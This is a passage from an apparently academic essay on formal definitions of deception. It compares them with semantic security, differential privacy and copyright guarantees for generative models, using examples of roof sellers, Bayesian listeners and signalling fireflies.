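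No explanation works for every possible listener, however, because an explanation is another message, and each listener has a belief about it too. "The roof leaks, and I mean that literally" might persuade Carl, or he might think it is what a liar would say. The impossibility argument applies to any message, however long, including one that explains how to read it.

If the baseline is the best alternative, a speaker who has a clearer message available can count as deceiving more listeners. Suppose a surveyor's report would bring both buyers to 0.95. If the seller could have handed it over but says only "the roof leaks", he now deceives Rosa as well as Carl, because she is at 0.9 when she could have been at 0.95.

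### Why the guarantee does not survive post-processing

A speaker fails the test when a listener comes to believe something false, and a listener needs no information to do that. She can wrongly convince herself that a roof is sound, for example, without ever having met the seller. To defeat an encryption scheme, however, an adversary must be reliably right about something hidden, which takes information that the scheme's designer can keep from her.

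Suppose half of all roofs leak, and a listener must guess whether a seller's roof leaks after hearing the seller describe it. The more closely the seller's words follow the facts, the more often the best possible guesser is right. But a contrarian listener who reverses the best guesser's answer is wrong whenever the best guesser is right.

| How often the message matches the roof | How often the best guesser is right | How often the contrarian is right |
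|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 51% | 51% | 49% |
| 90% | 90% | 10% |
| 100% | 100% | 0% |

The more informative a speaker is, the worse the worst listener does. Secrecy limits how well any adversary can do, and a designer achieves it by revealing nothing that an adversary can use. Non-deception for every listener must instead limit how badly any listener can do, and the only way for a speaker to guarantee that is also to reveal nothing.

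Reversing an answer is a form of post-processing. Secrecy survives post-processing, but accuracy may not. Rosa's belief after message A is 0.9, which is closer to the truth than the 0.5 she started with. Subtract it from 1 and the result is 0.1, which is Carl's belief. This step doesn't destroy any information, since anyone who knew about Carl's habit could undo it, but it turns an accurate belief into an inaccurate one. (Privacy theory has its own impossibility theorem, by Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor, but that one depends on what an adversary already knows, not on adversaries who reason badly.)

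Limiting the listener's computing power, which makes encryption with short keys possible, doesn't solve this either. Reversing an answer takes one step, so no reasonable limit excludes the contrarian.

One exception is a speaker who encrypts the truth with a semantically secure scheme and announces the result. Suppose the truth is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the listeners have limited computing power and no key. No listener can then guess the bit correctly noticeably less than half the time, because reversing that listener's guesses would break the encryption. Judged by average accuracy, this speaker passes, up to a negligible error. His messages contain the truth, but they are useless to anyone without the key.

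The guarantee would fail even if we judged speakers by their average effect instead of by each message, because the contrarian is right only 10% of the time on average, as the table shows. Averaging does seem fairer to honest experts. An expert who is right 90% of the time will sometimes mislead even the most careful listener, so one could object that the original test is too strict in counting each of those errors.

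### Listeners who respond at random

Practical definitions of deception also face the problem of the unrestricted listener. A post listed in *Deception*, LessWrong's index of writing on the subject, describes a police officer, Alice, who questions a murder suspect, Bob, and must decide whether to convict him. An omniscient observer, Judy, knows whether Bob is guilty and how Alice will react to everything he does. The post counts an observation as deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide without it.

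The post acknowledges that this gives strange results if Alice behaves like a random hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into an arbitrary-looking output. Judy would then classify observations as deceptive seemingly at random. Some results are odd even with a more ordinary Alice. If Bob is innocent but was the last person seen with the victim alive, honestly admitting this may count as deceptive because it makes a wrongful conviction more likely. If he invents a better alibi and Alice believes it, the alibi does not count as deceptive. The post responds that the classification should look more natural in a game such as poker between capable players. That is plausible, but it excludes the random Alice, and a claim about every listener has to include her.

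The random Alice also shows why the order of the quantifiers matters. Suppose she assigns "guilty" or "innocent" to each possible statement as if by coin toss, and always gives the same verdict on the same statement. Any one true statement has an even chance of leading her to the wrong verdict. If Bob has 20 ways of stating the truth, the chance that all 20 mislead her is 1 in 2²⁰, or about one in a million, so almost every such Alice has some true statement that would lead her to the right verdict. But each statement fails with half of the possible Alices, and Bob doesn't know which one is questioning him.

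### Every listener and every question

Byrnes (2024), in *Deceptive AI Deceptively-aligned AI*, calls an AI system deceptive if it knowingly gives a person false or misleading information. A reader objected that this would make every output of a highly capable system deceptive, because any output will almost certainly make some person's beliefs about something less accurate, and the system could predict some of these effects. The definition also can't require that the person be misled about everything, since nothing would then count as deceptive. The reader saw no obvious fix and concluded that whether an output is deceptive has to depend on the speaker's motive.

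This objection adds a second universal quantifier, so the promise must hold for every listener and for every question about which that listener has a belief. It is hard to keep even for one listener who reasons well. Suppose 60% of houses with leaking roofs have rotten timbers, compared with 10% of houses with sound roofs. A buyer who gives a leak a probability of 0.5 should give rot a probability of 0.35. The seller truthfully tells her that the roof leaks, she believes him completely, and her probability of rot correctly rises to 0.6. But the timbers in this house are not rotten. Although nobody has lied or reasoned badly, she is now closer to the truth about the roof and further from it about the timbers.

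The seller could add that the timbers are fine, but a similar problem will come up elsewhere. When a true statement rules out some possibilities, a credulous listener gives more probability to any false one that remains, as the doctor's patient did to the cyst, and so moves further from the truth about that possibility. A statement avoids this entirely only if it leaves no state open but the true one. A speaker can manage that when the only states are two conditions of a roof, but not when each state is a complete description of the world, which no one could finish saying. The reader's claim that every output misleads someone about something is therefore close to a theorem, at least for outputs that people take literally and that tell them anything new.

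Semantic security covers every question without extra work by the designer, because a ciphertext that reveals nothing usable about the plaintext can't help answer any question about it. A speaker who tries to inform people can't cover every question this way, because a statement can make a listener's belief about one question more accurate and a belief about another less accurate. He could limit his promise to named questions, as Tarsney does when he calls a statement deceptive with respect to a particular question. That would solve the problem with the timbers, but not the one with Carl, who has only one question and reaches the opposite of the correct answer.

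## How privacy theory escaped the same problem, and whether honesty can follow

Privacy researchers met a similar problem in the early 2000s. They modelled a definition of privacy for statistical databases on semantic security and found that every useful database fails it. They then changed the comparison the definition uses, and the new definition covers every adversary. One can make the same change for honesty, but the result depends heavily on a choice that the mathematics doesn't determine.

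### Dalenius's goal

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to published statistics should not enable anyone to learn something about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork points out in *Differential Privacy* that this goal foreshadowed semantic security, which Goldwasser and Micali first presented five years later.

Dwork and Smith (2009) recall in *Differential Privacy for Statistics* that the researchers who took up the problem in 2002 did not know Dalenius's paper. They started from semantic security and tried to prove that access to a database does not help an adversary compromise anyone's privacy. They could not prove it for adversaries with arbitrary auxiliary information, and it eventually became clear that no such proof was possible.

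Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, explain the difficulty with an example. Suppose exact heights are private, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. An adversary knows that the radio interviewer Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This tells him fairly little until he looks up the average, which gives him her exact height. Publishing the averages therefore violates Dalenius's goal, even if her data were never in the database.

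### How a useful answer unlocks a secret

Dwork and Naor prove that every useful release of data has this problem. For example, a town is about to announce whether most residents want a new bridge. You think there is a 10% chance that your neighbour Ann has diabetes. Someone who knows both the result and whether Ann has diabetes tells you, "Ann has diabetes if and only if most residents want the bridge." Your probability stays at 10%, because you consider both results equally likely. When the town announces the result, you know for certain whether Ann has diabetes.

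In the general proof, w is a bit string that answers the questions the database is meant to answer. The analyst must be able to learn w from the release but not predict it beforehand. A second string, y, is a privacy breach of ℓ bits, such as a patient's diagnosis. Anyone who has the whole database can find y, but anyone without the database would have to guess it.

1. Someone with the database finds a breach y and works out w.
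2. He picks a random seed s and applies a randomness extractor, a function that turns a long and partly predictable string into a shorter one that looks like fair coin tosses. The result, r = Ext(w, s), has ℓ bits.
3. He gives the adversary the auxiliary information z = (s, y ⊕ r). The symbol ⊕ means that he flips each bit of y wherever r has a 1, so he has encrypted y with a one-time pad whose key is r.
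4. The adversary learns w from the released statistics, computes r from w and s, and undoes the flips to get y.

A simulator that has z but no access to the statistics sees only a seed and what look like random bits. Let γ be the chance that the database contains no breach of length ℓ, µ the best chance of producing a breach without any auxiliary information, and ε the extractor's error. The adversary succeeds with probability at least 1 − γ and the simulator with probability at most µ + ε + 2^(−ℓ). The gap is therefore at least

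1 − (γ + µ + ε + 2^(−ℓ)),

which is close to 1 when all four terms are small.

The release has to be unpredictable enough to supply the key. The proof requires that no value of w be more probable than about 2^(−3ℓ). To hide a ten-bit secret, even the most likely value of w must therefore have a probability below about one in a billion. Large tables of statistics easily meet this condition. Adding noise doesn't prevent the attack if the answers remain roughly right, because a "fuzzy" extractor recovers the same key from any string close enough to w. Limiting the adversary's computing power doesn't prevent it either, because every step takes little computation once someone has found y.

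Dwork and Naor conclude that "the obstacle is usefulness itself". In encryption, a key lets the recipient read the message while the eavesdropper can't. A public database has no such key, because the analyst and the adversary may be the same person. Dwork adds that knowing a plaintext gives no clue to the ciphertext the eavesdropper will see, so the ciphertext can't serve as a shared key the way w does for z.

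The same construction produces false beliefs if the auxiliary information is false. Suppose a listener wrongly believes that Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. She reads the correct average in the table, subtracts two inches correctly, and becomes confident of the wrong height. A definition of honesty therefore has trouble with listeners other than the contrarian, because someone who reasons correctly from a false belief can draw a false conclusion from any message that tells her something new.

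### One person's data, in or out

Terry Gross lost privacy whether or not her data was in the database. Dalenius had compared what an adversary knows before and after seeing the statistics. Her case suggested the comparison that differential privacy makes instead, between what happens when the database includes one person's data and what happens when it doesn't.

A randomised algorithm K for releasing information is ε-differentially private if, for all databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in at most one person's record, and for every set T of possible outputs,

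Pr[K(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[K(D₂) ∈ T].

For ε = 0.1, exp(ε) is about 1.105, so one person's participation makes any output at most about 10.5% more probable. The probabilities come only from random choices inside K, and the definition assumes nothing about how the data arose.

Randomised response, an old technique for surveys on embarrassing subjects, satisfies this definition. Suppose each respondent answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and lies otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1. The researcher can still estimate the proportion of people whose true answer is yes, because she knows how often people lie.

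The curator can add random noise to a count, such as the number of people with an illness. Dwork and Smith describe a method whose noise has a standard deviation of √2/ε. At ε = 0.1 that is about 14 people, which hardly matters in a count of a million.

Post-processing can't weaken the guarantee. If an insurer uses the release to decide whether to cover Terry Gross, including her data changes the probability of a refusal by at most a factor of exp(ε), however the insurer reasons. The release may still harm her, since Dwork and Naor promise only that the presence of her data won't be the cause.

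Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008), in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*, restate this guarantee in terms of belief. Their adversary starts with any prior over databases, sees an output and updates by Bayes' rule. They compare his posterior with the one he would have formed from the same output if the algorithm had replaced person i's record with a fixed default. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private, then for every prior, every output and every person i, the two posteriors assign probabilities to any event that differ by at most

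exp(ε) − 1.

This is about 0.105 when ε is 0.1. The proof is short because the inequality limits how far each likelihood can change, and Bayes' rule carries that limit over to the posterior. A converse also holds, with slightly different constants, so the statements about beliefs and outputs are essentially equivalent.

Neither posterior needs to be close to the prior. In one example, a health insurer learns from a study that smoking is linked to lung disease and raises premiums for smokers, including Alice. She would have paid more even if she had refused to take part, so the study did not violate her privacy in this sense.

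*Interpreting Differential Privacy in Terms of Disclosure Risk* (Kazan, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the comparison with the prior succeeds after all. Employees answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether their manager supports them, and the manager sees noisy totals. If ε is 0.1 and the manager initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular employee said "no", his estimate after seeing the totals will be between 48% and 52%. That bound assumes that he already knows everyone else's answers, so anything he learns from the totals is about her.

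### The assumptions that remain

In *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011), Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected that nobody can provide both privacy and useful results without assumptions about how the data arose. Deleting a person's record doesn't always delete the traces of her participation. For instance, someone who joins a social network may introduce her friends to each other, and those friendships stay in the data after her record is deleted.

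Contagious disease, which Kazan and colleagues mention as a case where people's records are not independent, shows the difficulty. Suppose an infection spreads through a hospital ward so easily that either all 100 patients have it or none do. The hospital publishes the number of infected patients with the noise described above. The noise is around 14, so readers can easily tell 100 from 0 and learn whether any given patient is infected. The release is still differentially private, because removing one patient's record changes the count by only 1.

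Bassily, Groce and colleagues reply in *Coupled-Worlds Privacy* that learning a general fact about a population does not violate anyone's privacy. Many studies exist to find such facts, and it seems odd to call something a violation of a person's privacy if it would have happened whether or not she took part. On this view, the published count does not violate the patient's privacy, because the other 99 records would have revealed the infection without hers.

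Their framework lets the author of a definition choose the comparison. In the real world, an algorithm releases something computed from the full data. In an ideal world, a simulator releases something computed from "scrubbed" data, from which the author has removed whatever is supposed to make no difference. Scrubbing one person's record gives a version of differential privacy. A school that worries about its pupils as a group could instead ask for all of their records to be scrubbed, and the ward could do the same for its patients. (The framework can also limit which distributions of data the guarantee covers, in exchange for more accurate releases.)

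The theorem for arbitrary priors holds for the ward too, so the objection doesn't refute it. The patient's infection shows up in both posteriors, and the difference between them stays small. But the objection does show that a guarantee can cover every adversary and still depend on someone's judgement about which two worlds to compare, and that judgement determines which harms the guarantee ignores.

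### Comparing a speaker with an honest one

A definition of honesty can likewise compare the effects of two speakers, rather than a listener's beliefs before and after a message. Let S be the speaker under test and H a reference speaker whom we stipulate to be honest. We then require every listener's conclusions to have almost the same distribution after hearing S as after hearing H. The works on privacy don't apply this idea to deception, so what follows adapts their method and is not a published theorem.

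A conclusion can be anything the listener arrives at, such as a belief, a decision to buy or a guess about the roof. For a tolerance δ, the requirement is that for every listener L, every state θ and every set C of conclusions,

|Pr[L's conclusion after S is in C] − Pr[L's conclusion after H is in C]| ≤ δ,

with both probabilities taken in state θ.

This holds for all listeners exactly when S and H send nearly the same messages with nearly the same probabilities. The relevant measure is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of messages. In state θ it equals

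½ Σ |σ_S(m | θ) − σ_H(m | θ)|,

summed over all messages m, where σ_S and σ_H are the two speakers' rules. The requirement holds for every listener if and only if this distance is at most δ in every state.

To see why a small distance is enough, consider a listener who always responds to the same message in the same way. For any set C of conclusions, let T be the set of messages that lead her to a conclusion in C. Her chance of reaching a conclusion in C is the speaker's chance of sending a message in T, which differs by at most δ between S and H. A listener who responds partly at random behaves like a mixture of listeners with fixed responses. The difference for a mixture is no larger than the largest difference among its components, so it is also at most δ.

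For the converse, suppose the distance is more than δ in some state. Let T be the set of messages that S is more likely than H to send in that state. One possible listener concludes "the roof leaks" after any message in T and "the roof is sound" after any other. Her chance of concluding "the roof leaks" differs between the speakers by exactly this distance, so the requirement fails for her.

The proof assumes that the listener responds to the message and not to the speaker's identity. If she knows which speaker is talking and distrusts S, the same words will affect her differently. The proof allows her any auxiliary information about the state, as long as it doesn't reveal the random choices the speaker makes in wording his message.

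Suppose H reports what an ordinary inspection shows and says "the roof leaks" for 95% of leaking roofs, while S says it for 93%. Both say "the roof is sound" for the remaining leaking roofs and for every sound roof. The distance is 0 when the roof is sound and 0.02 when it leaks.

| Listener | Concludes "leak" after H | Concludes "leak" after S | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believes the message (Rosa) | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
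| Believes the opposite (Carl) | 5% | 7% | 2 points |
| Believes it four times in five, otherwise the opposite | 77% | 75.8% | 1.2 points |
| Always concludes "leak" | 100% | 100% | 0 |

No listener can make the difference larger than 2 points. A useful speaker can keep this version of the promise about every listener, though none could keep the original. The result resembles Goldwasser and Micali's theorem that semantic security is equivalent to indistinguishable encryptions. If we limit listeners to efficient computation, as cryptographers limit adversaries, the promise holds if no efficient algorithm can tell the messages of S from those of H.

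However, the equivalent condition doesn't mention a listener. It compares two rules for sending messages, and one could check it without knowing how people form beliefs. Everything the definition implies about honesty therefore comes from the choice of H. If we chose a deceptive speaker as H, that speaker would pass with a distance of zero. Nobody needs to trust a simulator in cryptography, because it never has the plaintext and so can't reveal it. H knows the state and could lie about it, so we have to stipulate that H is honest.

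### Rare lies and long conversations

A speaker can still tell an occasional outrageous lie when the total variation distance is small. Suppose that H says "a surveyor passed this roof last month" for 2% of sound roofs and never for a leaking one. S says it for 2% of roofs of either kind and otherwise copies H, so the distance is only 0.02. But a buyer who starts with a probability of 0.5 that the roof is sound, and takes S for someone like H, will become certain that it is sound even if it leaks. A buyer who knows how S behaves would stay at 0.5. If S sells 100,000 houses with leaking roofs, he tells this lie about 2,000 times.

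Privacy researchers rejected total variation for the same reason. Kasiviswanathan and Smith describe an algorithm that picks one of n people at random and publishes that person's full record. Dwork and Smith call this a lottery that "always has a victim", yet changing one record shifts the algorithm's output distribution by only 1/n in total variation.

Differential privacy rules out the lottery by bounding ratios. The corresponding condition for speakers is

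σ_S(m | θ) ≤ exp(ε) × σ_H(m | θ) for every m and θ,

together with the same inequality with S and H exchanged. S may then never say anything that H would never say in the same state, so the lie about the surveyor is out. This condition is more demanding for the first pair of sellers as well. S calls a leaking roof sound 7% of the time and H does so 5% of the time, so S makes this mistake 1.4 times as often, and ε must be at least ln 1.4, or about 0.34. It seems the better choice if we care about the person who hears the rare message. It doesn't bring the listener back into the definition, though, since it too compares only the two rules.

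Small differences also add up over many messages. Suppose a listener checks what a seller says about 1,000 leaking roofs and decides that he hides leaks if he calls at least 60 of them sound. H will call about 50 sound and S about 70. She reaches this verdict about 9% of the time with H and about 90% with S, although the probability of any single message differs by no more than 0.02 between them. A guarantee for a long conversation has to compare the speakers over the whole conversation, or set the tolerance for each message low enough to keep the total difference acceptable.

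### Which speaker should serve as the reference

H may mislead some listeners. In the table, Carl reaches the wrong conclusion about a leaking roof 95% of the time when he listens to H. The definition guarantees only that listening to S instead would not change his situation much, just as differential privacy doesn't protect Alice from what an insurer learns about smokers. This limit is reasonable, since Carl would have gone wrong with an honest speaker too. But summarizing the guarantee as "S does not deceive" would mislead Carl.

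The definition gives worse results if S knows more than H. Suppose S is an expert who knows exactly which roofs leak and deliberately calls 5% of the leaking ones sound. H also calls 5% of leaking roofs sound, but only because the inspection missed the leak. Their messages have the same distribution in each state, so S passes with a distance of zero despite lying. We can repair this by treating what S knows as part of the state and letting H know it too. H would then always report a leak that S knows about, and the distance would rise to 0.05. But the repair requires someone to find out what S knew, which is often the point in dispute when people disagree about deception.

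An honest expert has the opposite problem if we keep the less informed H, because he can fail the test by being too accurate. Suppose he correctly reports 99% of leaking roofs and H correctly reports 95%. The distance between them is 0.04, so he fails a test with a tolerance of 0.02. The requirement stays the same if we ask only that no listener be wrong noticeably more often after S than after H, because Carl, who believes the opposite of each message, is wrong about a leaking roof 99% of the time with the expert and 95% of the time with H.

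Honest speakers also differ in style. One seller says "the roof leaks" and another says "the roof isn't watertight". If each always uses his own phrase, the distance between them is 1, the largest possible, because some conceivable listener responds to the two phrases in opposite ways. We could accept any speaker who is close to at least one member of a family of honest reference speakers, but the reference speaker H must be the same in every state. Suppose one honest seller always describes the roof accurately and another talks only about the garden. A third copies the first when the roof is sound and the second when it leaks. In every state he says exactly what some honest seller would have said, but buyers hear about the roof from him only when it is sound. Requiring him to match the same honest seller in both states correctly rules him out.

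Differential privacy avoids much of this problem because it compares an algorithm's output with the output of the same algorithm on slightly different data. The nearest counterpart for honesty might be to compare what a speaker says with what the same speaker would say without a motive to mislead. For a seller on commission, this would show whether the commission changes what he tells buyers. But a seller who lies out of habit would pass, since he would say the same things without the commission. The test is also impractical because nobody can rerun a real conversation with the motive removed.

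### Near access-freeness

Computer scientists have tried a definition of this shape for copyright. A generative model, such as a program that writes text or draws pictures, may reproduce works from its training data. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, compare the model p with a "safe" model that had no access to the work in question. They call p near access-free if, for every copyrighted work c in a given set and every prompt x, the output of p diverges from that of the safe model by at most k bits. With the stricter of their two measures of divergence, this means that for any set E of outputs,

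p(E | x) ≤ 2^k × safe_c(E | x).

If E is the set of outputs substantially similar to c, the inequality limits how often p copies c. If the safe model would produce such an output by accident with probability 10⁻¹² and k = 10, then p produces one with probability at most about 10⁻⁹. Comparing p with the safe model fits copyright law, which permits accidental resemblance and requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant had access to the work.

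Vyas and colleagues leave the choice of safe model open, as a qualitative question whose answer may depend on the application. One option is to retrain the model without the data that give access to c. They also accept that the safe model will sometimes copy. If a user types "print the following text" and pastes in a poem, both models will print the poem, and p doesn't violate the definition by doing so. They compare this to pasting a text into a word processor, where the software isn't to blame. Under the definition for speakers, the mistakes Carl makes after listening to H likewise don't count as a violation.

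Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, shows that near access-freeness does not prevent copying. The bound applies to each prompt separately, and each answer may leak up to k bits. For any positive k, he constructs a model whose every answer is within k of pure coin tosses, yet a user who asks enough questions can reconstruct the entire training set with probability above 0.99. He calls a training method "tainted" if one fixed user, knowing only the works' unprotected ideas, can extract works from any dataset in this way. Such a user can't be at fault, since the user can't have known the contents of every possible dataset.

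A speaker can use the same trick. Suppose H answers every question by tossing a fair coin, and S says "yes" with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5. Each answer is within 0.01 of H's. Over 100,000 answers, S says "yes" about 51,000 times and H about 50,000 times, while chance typically accounts for a difference of about 160. A listener who counts can therefore read a message in the total. By varying the bias from one batch of answers to the next, S can spell out any claim, including a false one, even though each answer stays close to H's and H's coin tosses convey nothing.

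Cohen also reports a criticism by Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann, who argue that near access-freeness gets the law wrong. Someone who copied a work from the plaintiff can't defend himself by saying he would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else. Similarly, a seller who misled a buyer on purpose couldn't excuse himself by saying that an honest seller might have misled her by accident.

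Cohen's own definition gives up on protecting every user. He imagines a "clean room" in which the model has been trained without a given work or anything derived from it. A user is blameless to degree β if, in the clean room, he would produce something similar to an excluded work with probability at most β. A good training method must then keep his probability of copying in the real world below some limit κ. Cohen proves that differentially private training achieves this when the dataset contains at most one item derived from each copyrighted work. With N such works and the simplest form of differential privacy, κ can be as low as

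(exp(ε) × N + 1) × β.

For ε = 1, N = 10,000 and β = 10⁻⁹, that is about 0.00003. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β on the order of 10⁻⁹, but he concedes that nobody, including the user, can check whether a user is blameless.

With the same step, comparison to the reference speaker gives a definite guarantee. Suppose a listener would reach a false conclusion after hearing H with probability at most β. If S is within δ of H over everything she hears, she reaches a false conclusion after hearing S with probability at most β + δ. For Rosa and a leaking roof, that is 0.05 + 0.02, or 7%. For Carl, the bound is 97%, which is too high to be useful.

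## Restricting the claim to listeners who reason correctly

Carl goes wrong because he misreads the seller. A speaker might fairly refuse responsibility for such listeners and promise only that he won't deceive people who read him correctly. The extreme case is the correctly informed Bayesian listener, who knows how common each state is and how often the speaker sends each message in each state, and who updates by Bayes' rule. If the definition covers only her, it becomes vacuous in the opposite way, because on average every speaker passes.

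### Why her average belief in the truth cannot fall

Let p be her prior probability for the true state θ, let P(m) be the overall probability that the speaker sends m, and let q(m) be her probability for θ after hearing m. Bayes' rule says

q(m) = p σ(m | θ) / P(m), and therefore σ(m | θ) = P(m) q(m) / p.

To find her average probability for θ when θ is true, we weight each q(m) by the chance of hearing m in that state:

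Σ σ(m | θ) q(m) = (1/p) Σ P(m) q(m)².

Averaged over all states, q(m) is just p, since Σ P(m) q(m) = p Σ σ(m | θ) = p. The average of a square is at least the square of the average, so Σ P(m) q(m)² ≥ p². Hence

Σ σ(m | θ) q(m) ≥ p.

The two sides are equal only if no message changes her probability for θ. *Posterior Probabilities* (Hart and Rinott, 2020) traces this inequality to earlier work, including Francetich and Kreps's "Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... on Average".

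The proof holds for any rule σ. Even if a swindler designs his rule to make buyers of leaking houses as confident as possible that the roof is sound, such a buyer who knows the rule will, on average, give a leak at least the probability she started with, so the worst he can do is tell her nothing. Her prior can be wrong, as long as it gives the true state some probability.

Hart and Rinott also prove a stronger result. Each value q of her posterior is q/p times as likely when θ is true as it is overall, so low values are rarer when θ is true. The chance that her probability for the truth falls to c times its prior value or lower is therefore at most c. If she starts at 0.5, no speaker has more than a 10% chance of driving her down to 0.05 or lower.

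Her expected surprise at the truth, measured by the logarithmic rule, can't rise either, but her expected Brier score can worsen. Suppose the doctor says "The test found no infection" to every patient without one, and the patient with the lump knows he does this. She is then correctly informed, yet whenever she has a tumour her Brier score worsens from 1.26 to 1.47, as it did when she took him at his word.

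The result can also fail for a true statement that covers several states. In an example adapted from Hart and Rinott, a roof is equally likely to be sound, to have a large leak or to have a small leak. A neighbour mentions damp with probability 3/8 if the roof is sound, 3/4 if the leak is large and 1/2 if it is small. The buyer starts with a probability of 2/3 that the roof leaks, and moves to 10/13 if the neighbour mentions damp and 6/11 if the neighbour doesn't. If the leak is small, the neighbour is equally likely to mention damp or not, so the buyer's probability that the roof leaks averages about 0.657, slightly below 2/3.

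More messages help in the long run. In a sequel, Hart and Rinott (2022) note that each new observation raises the average probability of the true state. If the observations are independent and no two states produce them at the same rates, that probability tends to 1. But with more than two states, the average probability of a false state may rise and fall many times along the way, even when the observations are coin tosses.

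### A seller who lies half the time

Sobel gives a two-state example in which the listener reasons perfectly but is still deceived under his definition. For example, suppose half of all roofs leak. The seller of a sound house always sends message B, "the roof is sound". The seller of a leaking house tosses a coin to choose between B and message A, "the roof leaks". The buyer knows how many roofs leak and how each seller chooses a message.

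Message A makes her certain of a leak. The probability that the house leaks and she receives message B is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the probability that it is sound and she receives B is 0.5. After B, her probability of a leak is therefore 0.25 / 0.75 = 1/3.

| True state | Message | How often | Her probability for the true state | Average in that state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | A | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
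| Leaking | B | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Sound | B | Always | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Both averages are above 1/2, as the theorem requires. Sobel still calls B deceptive when the roof leaks, because saying A would have led her to give the truth a probability of 1 instead of 1/3. B is also deceptive if we use her prior as the baseline, since 1/3 is less than 1/2. The seller passes only if we average over his messages, which lets his confessions offset his lies.

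Sobel accepts that a rational listener is not deceived "on average". The listener knows that the speaker will sometimes mislead her, but she can only prevent this by not listening, which would leave her worse off overall. Similarly, a sensible poker player knows that some of an opponent's large bets are bluffs but still has to treat a large bet as evidence of a good hand.

If we judge each message separately, the definition isn't vacuous for this listener. With two states and her prior as the baseline, a speaker passes exactly when each of his messages either reveals the state or is equally likely in both. If a message is more likely in one state, hearing it in the other state moves her away from the truth. A seller passes if he says nothing half the time, whatever the condition of the roof, and otherwise tells the truth. The seller who tosses a coin when the roof leaks fails.

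But the honest reference speaker H from the previous section also fails, because its inspection misses 5% of leaks. When H calls a leaking roof sound, a buyer whoputs the probability of a leak at 0.5 lowers it to about 0.05. H passes only if we redefine the state as what the inspection found.

### Good's theorem on the value of evidence

A better-known result concerns decisions. As Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, recounts, L. J. Savage in 1954 and I. J. Good in 1967 each showed that free information never has negative expected utility for someone who updates by conditioning on what she learns. If U(a) is the payoff of act a, then

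E[ max_a E(U(a) | m) ] ≥ max_a E(U(a)).

The left side is what she expects to get if she hears the message before choosing, and the right side is what she expects to get if she chooses without it. Whatever she hears, she can still choose the act she would have chosen without the message, so she chooses a different one only when she expects to gain. Graves extends the result to uncertain evidence, such as a message she may have misheard.

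Good's theorem averages over the states as well as the messages, so it guarantees less to a listener in an unlucky state. Suppose 60% of roofs leak, the seller behaves as before, and the buyer buys only if the roof is more likely sound than not. Without a message, she never buys, which is the right decision 60% of the time. After hearing B, her probability of a leak is 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43, so she buys. With the seller's messages, she is right 70% of the time overall.

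If the roof does leak, however, she used to be right every time and is now right half the time, even though the average probability she assigns to a leak has risen from 0.60 to 0.71. A speaker can therefore raise the average probability a perfect reasoner assigns to the truth in every state, and still cause her to make more mistakes in the state he wants to hide.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz argues that the theorem's conclusion is false in general and examines what the proof assumes. One assumption is that the information is free, which fails when a buyer's questions lead the seller to raise his price.

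### Whether an anticipated deception is still a deception

Fallis and Lewis held that the predatory fireflies' mimicry stops being deceptive once their prey have adjusted to it. In *Maybe Lying Can’t Exist?!*, Davis gives a numerical example. An area contains a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing with probability 1/2. Mates and predators flash the same signal. For a firefly whose responses fit these facts, seeing the signal raises the probability of a mate to 2/3 and of a predator to 1/3. If a predator is there, the signal has doubled the probability of the true state, from 1/6 to 1/3.

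Davis asks whether the deception is now "priced in", but is reluctant to accept that it disappears so easily. One answer in the essay comes from Brian Skyrms and Jeffrey Barrett, who base a signal's meaning on the cases where sender and receiver want the same thing. The flash means "mate" because mates use it to find each other, and the predator exploits that meaning. Fallis and Lewis later moved in this direction themselves. Their *Animal deception and the content of signals* offers a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver.

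Even under their earlier view, a listener can anticipate lies and still be deceived. The buyer in Sobel's example fully anticipates the seller's lies, yet B still lowers her probability of a leak from 1/2 to 1/3, so B misleads her by their original test too. The fireflies' flash passes that test because it also rules out an empty area, which raises the probability of a predator. If the only possibilities were a mate and a predator, and both always flashed, the flash would not change the probability of either.

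Two cases from readers of the essay suggest that this depends too much on how we divide up the states. In one, 49% of people are good and tell the truth, 49% are evil and tell the truth, and 2% are evil and lie. You ask a stranger whether he is good, and he says yes. If he is an evil liar, your probability that he is an evil liar has risen from 2% to about 4%, so by the logarithmic rule you are better informed. But your probability that he is evil has fallen from 51% to about 4%.

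In the other case, you are looking for something that is equally likely to be north, east, south or west. Two thirds of witnesses help you, and one third want to hinder you. The thing is in the north, and a hostile witness says "south". Your probability for north rises from 1/4 to 1/3, but your probability for south rises to 2/3, so you walk in the wrong direction. It is hard to accept a definition under which this witness does not deceive you. Under the Brier score he does, since your score worsens from 0.75 to 0.89.

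### Listeners who take the speaker at his word

Real listeners rarely know the speaker's rule. Sobel's credulous listener does not try to work it out and, like the doctor's patient, takes the speaker's words literally.

The average-accuracy theorem doesn't cover a credulous buyer. If the seller of a leaking house tosses his coin, she ends up certain of the truth half the time and certain of a falsehood the other half. Her average accuracy is 1/2, so she has gained nothing. If he lies about 80% of leaking roofs, it falls to 0.2.

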